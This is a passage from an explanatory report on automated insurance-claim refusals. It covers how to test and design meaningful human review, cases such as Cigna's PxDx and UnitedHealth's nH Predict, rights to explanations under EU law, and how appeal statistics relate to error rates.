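If the law requires human review, or a wrongful refusal could do serious harm, the insurer should either hold back the software's refusals until someone has checked them or run the trial on closed claims. Closed claims are safer, but reviewers may work differently when their decisions don't affect anyone's money.

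Two experienced adjusters then judge all 400 claims independently, and a third settles any disagreements. None of them should know what the software or the reviewer decided. The insurer records:

- wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals, counted separately, with the money involved
- the software's output before the reviewer saw it
- the time each review took and how long the claimant waited

With p₁ as the software's error rate, p₂ as the error rate after review and n as the number of cases in each group, the smallest difference the trial can reliably detect is about

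2.8 × √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}.

The 2.8 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two groups of 200, this gives:

| Errors by software alone | Errors after review must fall to about | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4% | 4.6 points |
| 10% | 3% | 7 points |
| 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 30% | 18% | 12 points |

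The trial can therefore detect a very good reviewer but could easily miss a moderately useful one. The insurer would need about 10,000 claims in each group to detect an improvement of one percentage point, like the one the law students added to the software.

The insurer can learn more from the same 400 claims by looking at what reviewers changed. Suppose the software got 20 of the 200 reviewed claims wrong. Reviewers corrected 12 of these errors but also changed three right answers to wrong ones, leaving 11 errors. Comparing the two groups isn't enough to establish a fall as small as this one, from 10% to 5.5%. But if reviewers' changes were as likely to introduce an error as to correct one, a split at least as uneven as 12 to three would happen only about 3.5% of the time, so the insurer has reasonable evidence that its reviewers help.

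The group without review is still useful for measuring how much longer claimants wait when a person is involved and, in a live trial, whether they complain less. To find out whether the software makes its reviewers' decisions worse, the insurer would need a third group of claims that people decide without seeing the software's output.

The 5.5% also estimates r, the reviewer's error rate in the review threshold. At $40 each, 200 reviews cost $8,000. If an error costs $3,000, preventing nine saves $27,000 and review is clearly worthwhile. If an error costs $600, preventing nine saves only $5,400 and the insurer loses money on the reviews.

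An ordinary sample may contain too few refusals. If the insurer refuses one claim in ten, only about 20 of the 200 reviewed claims will be refusals, and two or three of those might be wrong. The insurer should select more claims that the software marks for refusal, perhaps half the sample, and adjust for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

The panel's own mistakes make differences harder to see. If the panel is wrong about 5% of claims at random, a real fall in errors from 10% to 3% will look like a fall from 14% to 7.7%. The insurer should spread the reviews among a dozen or more people, because if two people review all 200 claims, it learns mainly about those two. It should also repeat the trial after several months, when the reviewers have got used to the software, and again whenever it installs a new model.

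## Set up review that can change the outcome

A trial can show an insurer whether its reviewers help, but the result depends heavily on how the insurer organizes their work. An experienced adjuster who sees only a score, has two minutes and needs a manager's permission to disagree will probably do little better than the software alone. The insurer has to decide which cases reach a person, whether the reviewer sees the software's answer first, what the reviewer can see and change, how much time each case gets, and how to judge and pay reviewers.

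### Which cases reach a person

A routing rule can select cases by amount, by the software's confidence, by outcome or at random.

Sending the largest claims to reviewers is easy to explain and covers the cases where a single error costs the most money. But it leaves small claims to the software, and a $300 refusal can hurt a poor patient more than a $3,000 refusal hurts a rich one. Sending reviewers the cases the software is least sure about gives them the ones where they are most likely to help, but misses errors the software makes with high confidence. Reviewers can catch such errors against claimants if they check every proposed refusal, though they will also spend time on many refusals that are plainly right. Reviewing a random sample covers too few cases to protect most claimants, but it can reveal errors that nobody thought to write a rule for.

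An insurer can combine these rules. A home insurer might let software pay claims under $1,000 when its confidence score is high, send larger claims and every proposed refusal to an adjuster, and have someone check a random 2% of the automatic payments.

### When only a person may refuse

Most US health insurers say that software can approve a request but only a person can refuse one on clinical grounds. Patients with clear cases get an immediate answer, and reviewers spend their time on cases where they might prevent a wrongful refusal, which usually does more harm than a wrongful approval. A regulator can also ask a named person to explain each refusal. But nobody checks the approvals, so the insurer pays for some care it doesn't have to cover, and doctors who learn what the software accepts can word their requests to match.

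Even when only human reviewers can refuse a request, the software still determines who is at risk of a refusal. Suppose two clinics each send an insurer 10,000 valid requests. The software flags 10% of the first clinic's requests for review and 20% of the second's, perhaps because it reads the second clinic's records badly. Reviewers wrongly refuse one in ten of the valid requests they see, whichever clinic sent them. The first clinic's patients then receive 100 wrongful refusals and the second's receive 200, which is twice the risk. An audit of the reviewers' decisions would miss this unless it also counted the requests that never reached them.

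The way software presents a flagged case can also influence the reviewer. If the screen opens on a drafted refusal letter and a send button, but approving the case requires a typed justification, refusing is easier.

Software can also end a request without formally refusing it, for example by asking for more documents and closing the file if none arrive within 30 days. Some patients will then lose their cover although no person decided against them. An insurer that promises human review of refusals should have a person check these files before they close, and count the closures as refusals.

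Mixing in requests that the software would have approved keeps reviewers from assuming that every file has a problem, as long as the reviewers cannot tell which requests were added. If an insurer adds 2,500 such requests to 10,000 flagged ones, they make up one case in five. At 12 minutes each, the added requests take 500 hours to review.

The insurer should also treat any change to the flagging rule as a decision about patients. Before the change takes effect, clinicians can run the new rule on past requests, count how many more it would flag, and read a sample of those extra requests.

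### Whether the reviewer sees the software's answer first

A software recommendation can alert a reviewer to something they missed, or lead them to stop looking. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment on when it helps, in which 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. Participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that a statement was true. They could also search the web, but GPT-4o had no internet access.

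Let x be the software's probability estimate and V(x) the share of statements that people classified correctly after seeing it. Software that picks the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). If V(x) is lower than that, the software should decide alone. If V(x) is higher, involving a person improves accuracy.

When the software was completely unsure (x = 0.5), people were right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for the software. But they did worse than the software when x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, mainly because they trusted their own evidence too much. 16% of the statements they called definitely true were false, and 29% of those they called definitely false were true. They also made less effort when the software was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it was unsure about.

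Agarwal and colleagues used these results to predict how accurate other designs would be.

| Who decides | Predicted share right |
|---|---|
| Software when confident, people with its estimate otherwise | 75.1% |
| Software when confident, people without its estimate otherwise | 74.8% |
| People, with the estimate | 73.5% |
| Software alone | 73.3% |
| People, with one of three rough estimates | 73.2% |
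| People, without the estimate | 67.3% |

They then tested the five designs that involve people in a second experiment, and every result came within 1.6 percentage points of the prediction.

Showing people the software's estimate helps a lot when they must decide every case, although they then do only as well as the software. It adds almost nothing when the software may settle the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. An insurer using the second arrangement would lose little by hiding the software's answer from reviewers, and would then know that their judgments were independent.

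The design in which only a person may refuse falls between these two. Reviewers receive both the uncertain cases and the software's confident refusals, where people in the experiment did worse than the software. Claims reviewers who behave the same way will sometimes approve invalid claims. Their review can still be worthwhile because an insurer should not weigh all errors equally, although the experiment did. At the earlier invented costs of $3,000 per wrongful refusal and $1,000 per wrongful approval, a reviewer who prevents three wrongful refusals but approves eight invalid claims makes more errors than the software but cuts the loss from $9,000 to $8,000.

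The participants were also members of the public checking statements drawn from Wikipedia, while a claims reviewer has training and a file to read. The software has since improved. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best design would still give people a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements but would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

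Another difference from claims work is that the fact-checking participants and the software mostly drew on different information, so their judgments were only weakly correlated. A claims reviewer often reads the same file as the software. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models what happens when a person treats such overlapping evidence as independent. Suppose software recommends refusing a back operation because the notes do not mention physical therapy. The reviewer notices the same gap and now believes there are two reasons to refuse, when there is only one. In the model, a person who double-counts still benefits from the software's answer if the overlap is small. If the overlap is moderate, a sufficiently capable system still helps, but a weak one makes the person's decisions worse, so the firm should withhold the weak system's answer.

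The reviewer could also record a decision before seeing the software's answer, then reconsider. The software can still point out a missed page, and the insurer gets a record of the reviewer's independent judgment. But this takes longer, and people who overrate their own evidence may not change their minds. An insurer could use this method for one case in ten, which would be enough to show how often the software's answer changes a decision and whether those changes are improvements.

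### What the reviewer can look at and change

A reviewer can correct a mistake only if the available evidence reveals it. A software-generated summary saves time but may omit the one page that supports the claim. A reviewer with 12 minutes to read the full 55-page file may not find that page either. A reasonable compromise is a summary that links each statement to its source, with the whole file available and a rule that the reviewer must open the pages on which a refusal depends. The reviewer should also be able to call the claimant or doctor, since the missing fact may not be in the file.

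Some firms may want a supervisor to approve every override, to keep decisions consistent and stop reviewers from being too generous. This makes it slower to disagree with the software than to agree. If approval takes 10 minutes and a case takes 12, each override takes up nearly enough time to review another case. The child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did override faulty scores even though they needed a supervisor's approval, so such a rule does not make review useless. But a firm could get the same consistency by having supervisors check a random sample of all decisions, including those in which the reviewer agreed with the software.

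Reviewers need some authority over the software as well. An adjuster who finds that the software misread the same form in 20 files should be able to report the error and have someone suspend the rule that caused it. Otherwise the adjuster will keep correcting it, and a less careful colleague will let it through.

### How much time each case gets

If software flags 10,000 cases a month and a proper review takes 12 minutes, reviewing them all takes 2,000 hours. If each reviewer has 140 hours a month for this work, the firm needs about 14 reviewers. With only three, it has 420 hours, or about two and a half minutes per case.

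| Reviewers | Minutes per case if they review all 10,000 | Cases they can review at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2,100 |
| 7 | 5.9 | 4,900 |
| 14 | 11.8 | 9,800 |
| 15 | 12.6 | 10,500 |

A firm with three reviewers could hire more people or flag fewer cases. It could also keep spending 12 minutes on each case and let the other 7,900 wait, but the backlog would grow by that number every month. Or it could review the 2,100 cases in which a mistake would do the most harm and approve the rest. Those approvals would cost money, but the cost would appear in the firm's accounts. If the firm instead gave every case two and a half minutes, its costs would look low because claimants would bear the losses from its mistakes.

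The 12 minutes should be an average, not a limit. If four-fifths of the cases take four minutes and the rest take 44, the average is 12, but a 12-minute limit would cut short every difficult review. A reviewer who runs out of time will probably accept what the software proposed.

The firm also needs a plan for busy months. If a storm doubles the number of flagged claims, 14 reviewers have less than six minutes for each, and without a plan they will have to read less of each claim. An insurer can decide in advance to bring in contractors, pay small claims without review or tell claimants to expect a delay.

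### How to judge and pay reviewers

Speed targets shorten the wait for patients who need treatment. But speed is easier to measure than careful reading, and a firm that rewards only speed will get less careful reviews. If it pays contractors $8 a case, one who spends 12 minutes on each case earns $40 an hour, while one who signs after three minutes earns $160.

Paying a salary removes that temptation, although a salaried reviewer may still want a good performance rating. A rating based on agreement with the software gives the reviewer a reason to agree, and one based only on how many refusals survive an appeal gives the reviewer a reason to approve doubtful claims. It would be fairer to have experts re-judge a sample of the reviewer's cases, like the panel in the 400-claim trial. This is expensive, so the firm would have to rely on a few dozen cases per reviewer and treat small differences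 between reviewers as chance.

### Cigna's PxDx

The best-known account of nominal review concerns PxDx, a system that the health insurer Cigna built more than a decade ago. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, described it in a 2023 investigation with The Capitol Forum, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. Cigna listed the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses. Software turned down bills that did not match the list, and company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

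According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At 12 minutes a case, the same refusals would have kept 214 reviewers busy for both months.

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal, with a nurse and a doctor reading the file, could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars to process. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about as much, so paying was often cheaper. Signing refusals in bulk through PxDx made refusing cheaper. Cigna also expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

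The list shows how much software can influence refusals even when a doctor signs every one. In 2014, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its staff estimated that adding the test to the list would produce more than 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added it, and so largely decided to refuse those patients before any doctor received their claims.

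Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PxDx lets doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and that the reviews do not deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Patients may still have to pay the bill, however. One man owed $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency, until an outside reviewer ruled seven months later that the test was medically necessary.

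Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They allege that its plans promised decisions by a medical director, and that using PxDx broke this promise. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not sue over the use of PxDx (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). A Cigna medical officer had given evidence that PxDx did not handle those three plaintiffs' claims, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Even though they were suing over the system, the plaintiffs could not tell from outside whether it had processed their claims.

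Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that Drozd let the lawsuit continue but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, allowing the plaintiffs to revise and refile them. By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that the plaintiffs ask in October to represent a wider class of patients, and that Cigna respond by January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

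### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, predicts how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Its predictions may have guided clinicians' decisions. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse care that Medicare Advantage plans owed the patients.

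UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its Optum division said that the tool is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Both sides could be partly right, because a prediction can influence a decision that a person formally makes. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* summarizes an investigation by the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had given clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. For a projected stay of 20 days, that is a margin of less than five hours. If the goal applied to an average, staff could keep one patient longer only by sending another home sooner. A clinician with such a goal might examine every patient carefully and still have a strong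 reason to follow the software's projection.

The court has not decided whether the allegations are true. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) recounts that Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The March 2026 order also requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how it developed nH Predict, how its internal AI board oversaw the tool, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations about care. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, but the staff's targets may be more informative about whether the review was real.

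The order also cites a 2024 US Senate report that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That increase alone does not show who made the decisions or whether they were wrong.

The lawsuit was still in progress in late 2026. Under the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31 to ask to represent a class, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

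### The Labor Department's case against UMR

UMR, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes claims for employers that fund their own health plans. The US Department of Labor sued it in July 2023 on behalf of patients in at least 2,136 plans. The department alleged that for three years UMR refused every claim for a urine drug test without asking whether the patient needed it. According to Healthcare Dive, the department also alleged that UMR changed this policy in 2018 only after it found that 98% of the refusals of claims from emergency rooms had been overturned on appeal.

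The department also objected that UMR used lists of diagnoses to decide emergency room claims, because the legal test depends on the patient's symptoms. Someone with severe chest pain may reasonably go to an emergency room even if the diagnosis turns out to be heartburn. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI.

Becker's *UnitedHealth to pay $20M to settle emergency claims lawsuit from Labor Department* reports the department's allegation that in 2019 UMR changed its stated reason for refusing drug test claims from a lack of medical necessity to a request for more records. Such a change can matter a great deal where the law requires clinician review only for medical refusals, because an insurer would report fewer of them while its patients' claims might still go unpaid.

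UnitedHealth said the settlement involved administrative processes no longer in place, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *UnitedHealth paying $20.25M to settle lawsuit alleging improper denial*. In the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025), UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million, plus penalties, without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed not to use the two challenged policies again unless the law changes. Patients could receive $68.85 for each drug test, or up to $172.12 if they proved they had paid more.

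Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025) reports that the court approved the deal in March 2025. The approval ended the department's case without a ruling on whether UMR had broken the law. The last payments to patients were due in early 2026. UMR covers the administrative costs but charges the payments to the employers' plans, which would have paid the claims in the first place, so the settlement probably cost UMR much less than $20.25 million.

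### Signs of nominal review

An investigator can often estimate the time per case without access to the reviewers' screens. One Cigna doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, according to ProPublica. Even if the doctor had worked on nothing else for 280 hours, that would be about eight seconds per claim. How long a review should take depends on the task. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm that a policy lapsed a year before a fire, but it is far too little to decide whether a patient needs surgery. Reviewers can leave files open to make their times look longer, so the insurer should also record which documents they opened.

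Bulk sign-off is clearer evidence, because nobody can weigh 50 patients' circumstances with one click. A firm may have good reasons to treat identical cases together, for instance when it rejects 50 copies of the same bill. It should then call the process automated and meet the legal conditions for automation.

Targets tied to the software's output are a warning sign even if reviewers take their time. These include targets for how often reviewers agree with the software, how closely a patient's stay matches its prediction, or how many of its proposed refusals they confirm. The investigator should ask for scorecards and bonus rules, since the only guidance in the written procedures may be that clinicians use their own judgment.

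An override rate near zero is also suspicious, but it proves nothing by itself. The table shows two invented insurers, each with software that proposes 10,000 refusals.

| | Accurate software, careful reviewers | Poor software, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals proposed | 100 | 2,000 |
| Wrongful refusals corrected | 80 | 100 |
| Correct refusals changed by mistake | 20 | 0 |
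| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of wrongful refusals caught | 80% | 5% |

A high override rate is ambiguous too, since it may come from excellent reviewers, terrible software or people who change answers at random.

Records of what reviewers changed are more useful. Coverager's *The NAIC Is Building an AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), a column by the head of a company that sells software for claims letters, suggests that insurers keep the software's draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. It also suggests tracking how often reviewers correct the software and what they correct. If reviewers fix spelling in hundreds of refusal letters but never change a refusal, the insurer should find out why.

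The most direct way to test whether reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. The insurer takes closed cases with known answers, changes the software's output to a wrongful refusal and mixes the cases into the reviewer's ordinary work. Each file must contain the evidence needed to spot the mistake, and the system must stop the refusal from reaching a real claimant. Reviewers should know that the insurer runs such tests, but not which cases are planted. Airport security similarly projects images of weapons onto X-ray screens.

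A few dozen planted errors can reveal a serious problem. A reviewer who catches one error in ten would miss all 30 planted errors only about 4% of the time, so someone who misses all 30 is very probably catching fewer than one in ten. The planted errors should resemble the software's real mistakes, because a reviewer may notice an absurd refusal and still miss a subtle one. If most reviewers miss the planted errors, the insurer should look first at their caseload, their targets and what their screens show them.

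## Give affected people reasons and a way to challenge

Even good reviewers miss some of the software's mistakes, and some refusals take effect before anyone reviews them. The person wrongly refused then has to get the decision changed. If an insurer refuses to pay $1,200 for a back scan, the patient may have to find out how the insurer decided, get its reasons, correct a wrong fact, appeal to the insurer, ask for an outside review, and complain to a regulator or sue. People give up at each step, often because of obstacles the insurer could remove.

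### Finding out that software was involved

A refusal letter may carry a doctor's signature even if software did nearly all the work. The patient cannot tell from the letter whether software was used, just as the patients who sued Cigna could not tell whether PxDx had processed their claims. If she doesn't know about the software, she won't ask how it works or use any right that depends on its involvement, such as the GDPR's right to human intervention.

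Some laws now require firms to disclose their use of AI. South Korea's Basic AI Act, for example, requires them to tell users in advance when a product or service relies on generative or high-impact AI (Shany, 2025, *Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*). But a patient can't learn from a general warning in her policy documents how the insurer handled a scan she requested two years later. The insurer should state in the refusal letter whether software made or recommended the decision and whether a person examined her records. An insurer that keeps proper records of its reviews already has this information.

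### Getting reasons she can answer

An insurer that writes only that a scan is "not medically necessary" gives the patient nothing to respond to. If it explains that it covers the scan after six weeks of physical therapy and found only two weeks in her records, she can send the missing records, finish the therapy or explain why she can't.

In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) on how much a firm must explain after a fully automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit as too poor. When she asked the agency how it had reached that result, it replied that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good. It refused to tell her more, citing trade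 secrecy.

The court held that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release on the judgment, adds that sending her an algorithm would not be enough. One suitable method is to tell her how much a change in her data would have changed the result. An agency might explain that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of five months.

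An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose much more, including its formula and the exact value it assigned to each factor. A specialist could check the score with the formula, but most customers could not. The court's standard suits ordinary customers better, although it makes a false explanation harder to detect. The customer is partly protected because she can see the personal data the agency holds about her and check it for errors, and the agency must explain any difference between the result it told her and the one it used.

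A firm can still ask to keep some details secret, but it must show them to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. Austrian law had generally let firms withhold trade secrets, but the court ruled that a country may not decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

The court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, because people cannot argue effectively against reasons they don't understand. The ruling covers only decisions that software makes alone. If an adjuster genuinely decides a claim, the claimant has to rely on insurance law to get an explanation. The EU's AI Act also requires some explanation of the software's role in decisions that involve high-risk systems, as Shany notes, but most private insurance claims fall outside the high-risk category.

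Companies that explain automated decisions poorly can be fined. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company whose software had refused credit card applications from several customers with good credit. According to the announcement, HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company did not give these customers adequate information when they asked for reasons. Datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that the company replied with boilerplate. If a proper answer takes an employee an hour and costs €50, the fine would have paid for more than 9,800 such answers.

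The authority fined the company for its answers, not for refusing the cards. It reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty. In an earlier case, Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 for not properly explaining an automated credit card refusal, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision making*.

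### Correcting the record

A specific reason may show that the firm had a fact wrong. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, recounts how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The error was discovered only when one employee took the trouble to look into it.

US health insurers refuse many claims over paperwork. On HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance under the Affordable Care Act (ACA), a quarter of the reasons insurers gave for refusing in-network claims in 2024 were administrative, such as a missing document or a late or duplicate bill. Only 5% concerned medical necessity. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), which analyzes these figures, gives the example of a claim refused because someone misspelled the patient's name. A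 corrected claim can fix that without an appeal. Another 36% of the reasons were listed as "other", so regulators cannot tell how many more refusals a correction would have reversed.

People give up at this step because the mistake is often in someone else's records. The patient with the back pain may have to persuade her clinic to add four weeks of therapy to its notes, then get the insurer to read them. The insurer should tell her which record it relied on and who supplied it. Once she has corrected the record, the insurer should reconsider her request without her having to ask, or she might fix the mistake and still go without the scan. It should also check whether the same fault affected other patients.

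### Appealing to the insurer

KFF has published three recent sets of figures on refusals and appeals. The marketplace figures for 2024 cover bills for treatment patients had already received. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers requests made before treatment. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has 2025 figures for only the largest insurers and leaves out drugs. Its figures in the table are for standard, non-urgent requests.

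| Decisions | Year | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACA marketplace, in-network claims | 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| ACA marketplace, prior authorization | 2025 | 18% | Not available | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization | 2025 | 12% | Not available | 67% |

In at least the 2024 Medicare Advantage figures, the success rates include appeals that won only part of what the patient wanted. The 2025 rows cover different insurers and requests from the 2024 rows, so comparing them does not show a trend.

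Patients with marketplace plans appealed about 263,000 of some 85 million refused claims, or roughly one in 320. Some of the other claims were too small to be worth appealing, and some patients may never have had to pay the bill. Patients with Medicare Advantage plans appealed far more often, perhaps because they still needed the treatment and their doctors wanted to provide it.

An insurer can encourage appeals by sending a copy of the file and a form with the case details filled in and the deadline at the top. It can also accept a phone call or a plain letter as an appeal, so that a patient does not lose her chance by using the wrong form. Someone who did not make the original decision should hear the appeal, as federal rules require for medical refusals in employer health plans.

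### Outside reviewers, regulators and courts

If the insurer rejects the appeal, the patient may be able to ask an independent reviewer to decide. Marketplace patients did so at least 5,881 times in 2024, which was 4% of the appeals they had lost and about one in 14,000 of all refused claims. Many people don't know about this option. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults, and only 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a legal right to an outside appeal.

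If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal on appeal, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer, so the patient doesn't need to know she has a right to that review. Federal inspectors have suggested that this makes insurers check their refusals more carefully at the first appeal, which may partly explain why more of those appeals succeed, according to KFF. Other insurers could do the same, and the cost would be modest as long as few people file the first appeal.

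A complaint to a regulator can change a firm's whole process, but it rarely helps the complainant in time. In August 2024, the privacy group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority about an energy company that had rejected a customer because of an automated credit assessment. Thirteen months later, the authority ruled that the credit agency KSV1870 had used fully automated scoring unlawfully, and the authority immediately restricted the practice, according to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*. The customer would have needed another electricity supplier long before then, though the ruling should help later applicants.

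Courts can award money, but often too little to make a lawsuit attractive. A court in Bremen gave €1,000 to a man who could not rent a home or get insurance because of his SCHUFA score, according to IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules*. The firm may have replaced its software several times by the time a case reaches a judge, so it needs to keep the data and software version it used, the output and a record of what any reviewer did.

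### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate covers only the refusals that someone appealed, so patients winning four out of five appeals does not mean that four out of five refusals are wrong.

Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, 100 patients appeal and 80 of them win. If the appeals were all decided correctly, 80 of those refusals were wrong and 20 were right. The share of all 1,000 refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if the other 900 were all correct, to 98%, if they were all wrong.

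Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, w the share of appeals that succeed and s the share of unappealed refusals that are wrong. The share of all refusals that are wrong is

aw + (1 − a)s.

The insurer's records give a and w but not s.

| Unappealed refusals that are wrong (s) | All refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 98% |

The overturn rate equals the error rate only in the third row, where people who don't appeal happen to be wrongly refused just as often as people who do. Patients and doctors probably appeal more often when they have a strong case, which would make the overturn rate higher than the error rate. But people who are very ill, poor or unsure of their English may have strong cases and never appeal.

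Based on the 2024 figures for Medicare Advantage, anywhere from 9% to 98% of refusals could have been wrongful. For marketplace claims, the range is 0.1% to 99.8%, so the appeals are almost useless for judging the insurers' accuracy.

Even the lower limits are uncertain, because a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. As KFF points out, the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor sent with the appeal. An insurer may also give in because a claim is too small to argue over. A failed appeal doesn't prove the refusal was right either, since the insurer may have wrongly rejected the appeal. In 2024 Centene reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage refusals that its members appealed, while Kaiser reversed 51%. Centene may wrongly refuse more requests, or it may be more willing to correct itself. An insurer could lower its overturn rate, and so appear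 more accurate, by rejecting more appeals.

To find s, outside reviewers can examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. If they check 100 of the 900 and find that 20 were wrong, the best estimate is that 180 of the 900 were wrong, which brings the total to 260, or 26%. Because the sample is small, the true figure probably lies between 19% and 33%, a much narrower range than 8% to 98%.

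The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of refusals. Medicare Advantage patients left about 3.6 million refusals unappealed in 2024. If a fifth of those were wrong, reviewing a random sample of 400 would be enough to estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about four percentage points. At a hypothetical $300 per case, the reviews would cost $120,000.

The reviewers should get each patient's full medical records as well as the file the insurer had. They can then count the refusals that were wrong even based on the insurer's file separately from those that were wrong only because a document was missing. More careful review by the insurer would reduce the first group, while better requests for documents would reduce the second. The insurer should also pay for the care it wrongly refused patients in the sample.

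The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a similar audit in 2022. The office reviewed a random sample of refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued during one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone appealed. About 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Patients won more than 80% of their appeals that year but appealed only 7.5% of refusals, so from appeals alone, one could conclude only that between about 6% and 99% of refusals were wrong. The audit's 13% is near the bottom of that range, but with millions of refusals, it still represents many patients.

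### Appeals written with AI

AI can now do much of the work that makes people give up on appealing. A patient can upload her denial letter, policy and medical notes to a chatbot and get a draft appeal within minutes. Specialized services such as Fight Health Insurance and Claimable have offered similar help since 2024. KFF notes that companies are also promoting tools that catch paperwork errors and predict whether an insurer will pay.

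KFF's figures cannot show how much difference these tools make. Patients appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023, before most of the specialized tools existed. In 2024 they appealed 11.5%. For 2025, insurers had to publish what percentage of appeals succeeded but not how many they received.

A company's advertised success rate would not show whether its tool works either, since its customers may have had unusually strong cases. A patient group could run a better test by offering a tool to a random half of the people who ask it for help. If 60 out of 100 people offered the tool eventually got their treatment covered, compared with 40 out of 100 people not offered it, the tool probably caused the difference. The test should count everyone offered the tool, including those who never appealed, because the main benefit may be that more people appeal.

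A chatbot that drafts an appeal may cite a study that does not exist or misstate the patient's history, and an insurer that spots one false statement may distrust the rest. The patient's doctor should check the medical claims before the patient sends the letter.

Insurers have joined doctors and consumer advocates in calling for new protections or oversight of AI in claims and appeals, according to KFF, which cites worries about accuracy, privacy and bias. These calls concern AI used by both insurers and patients, so they do not show how insurers are handling appeals that patients write with AI.

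If appeals increased sharply, an insurer would have to hire more people, refuse fewer requests or use software to read the appeals. If each appeal takes an hour, 1,000 refusals produce 115 hours of work at the 2024 Medicare Advantage appeal rate, and would produce 500 if half of patients appealed. Using software is the cheapest option, but it could leave one program answering appeals written by another while the patient waits. Software could still summarize the new evidence for a person who makes the decision.

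### Review before a refusal or an appeal after it

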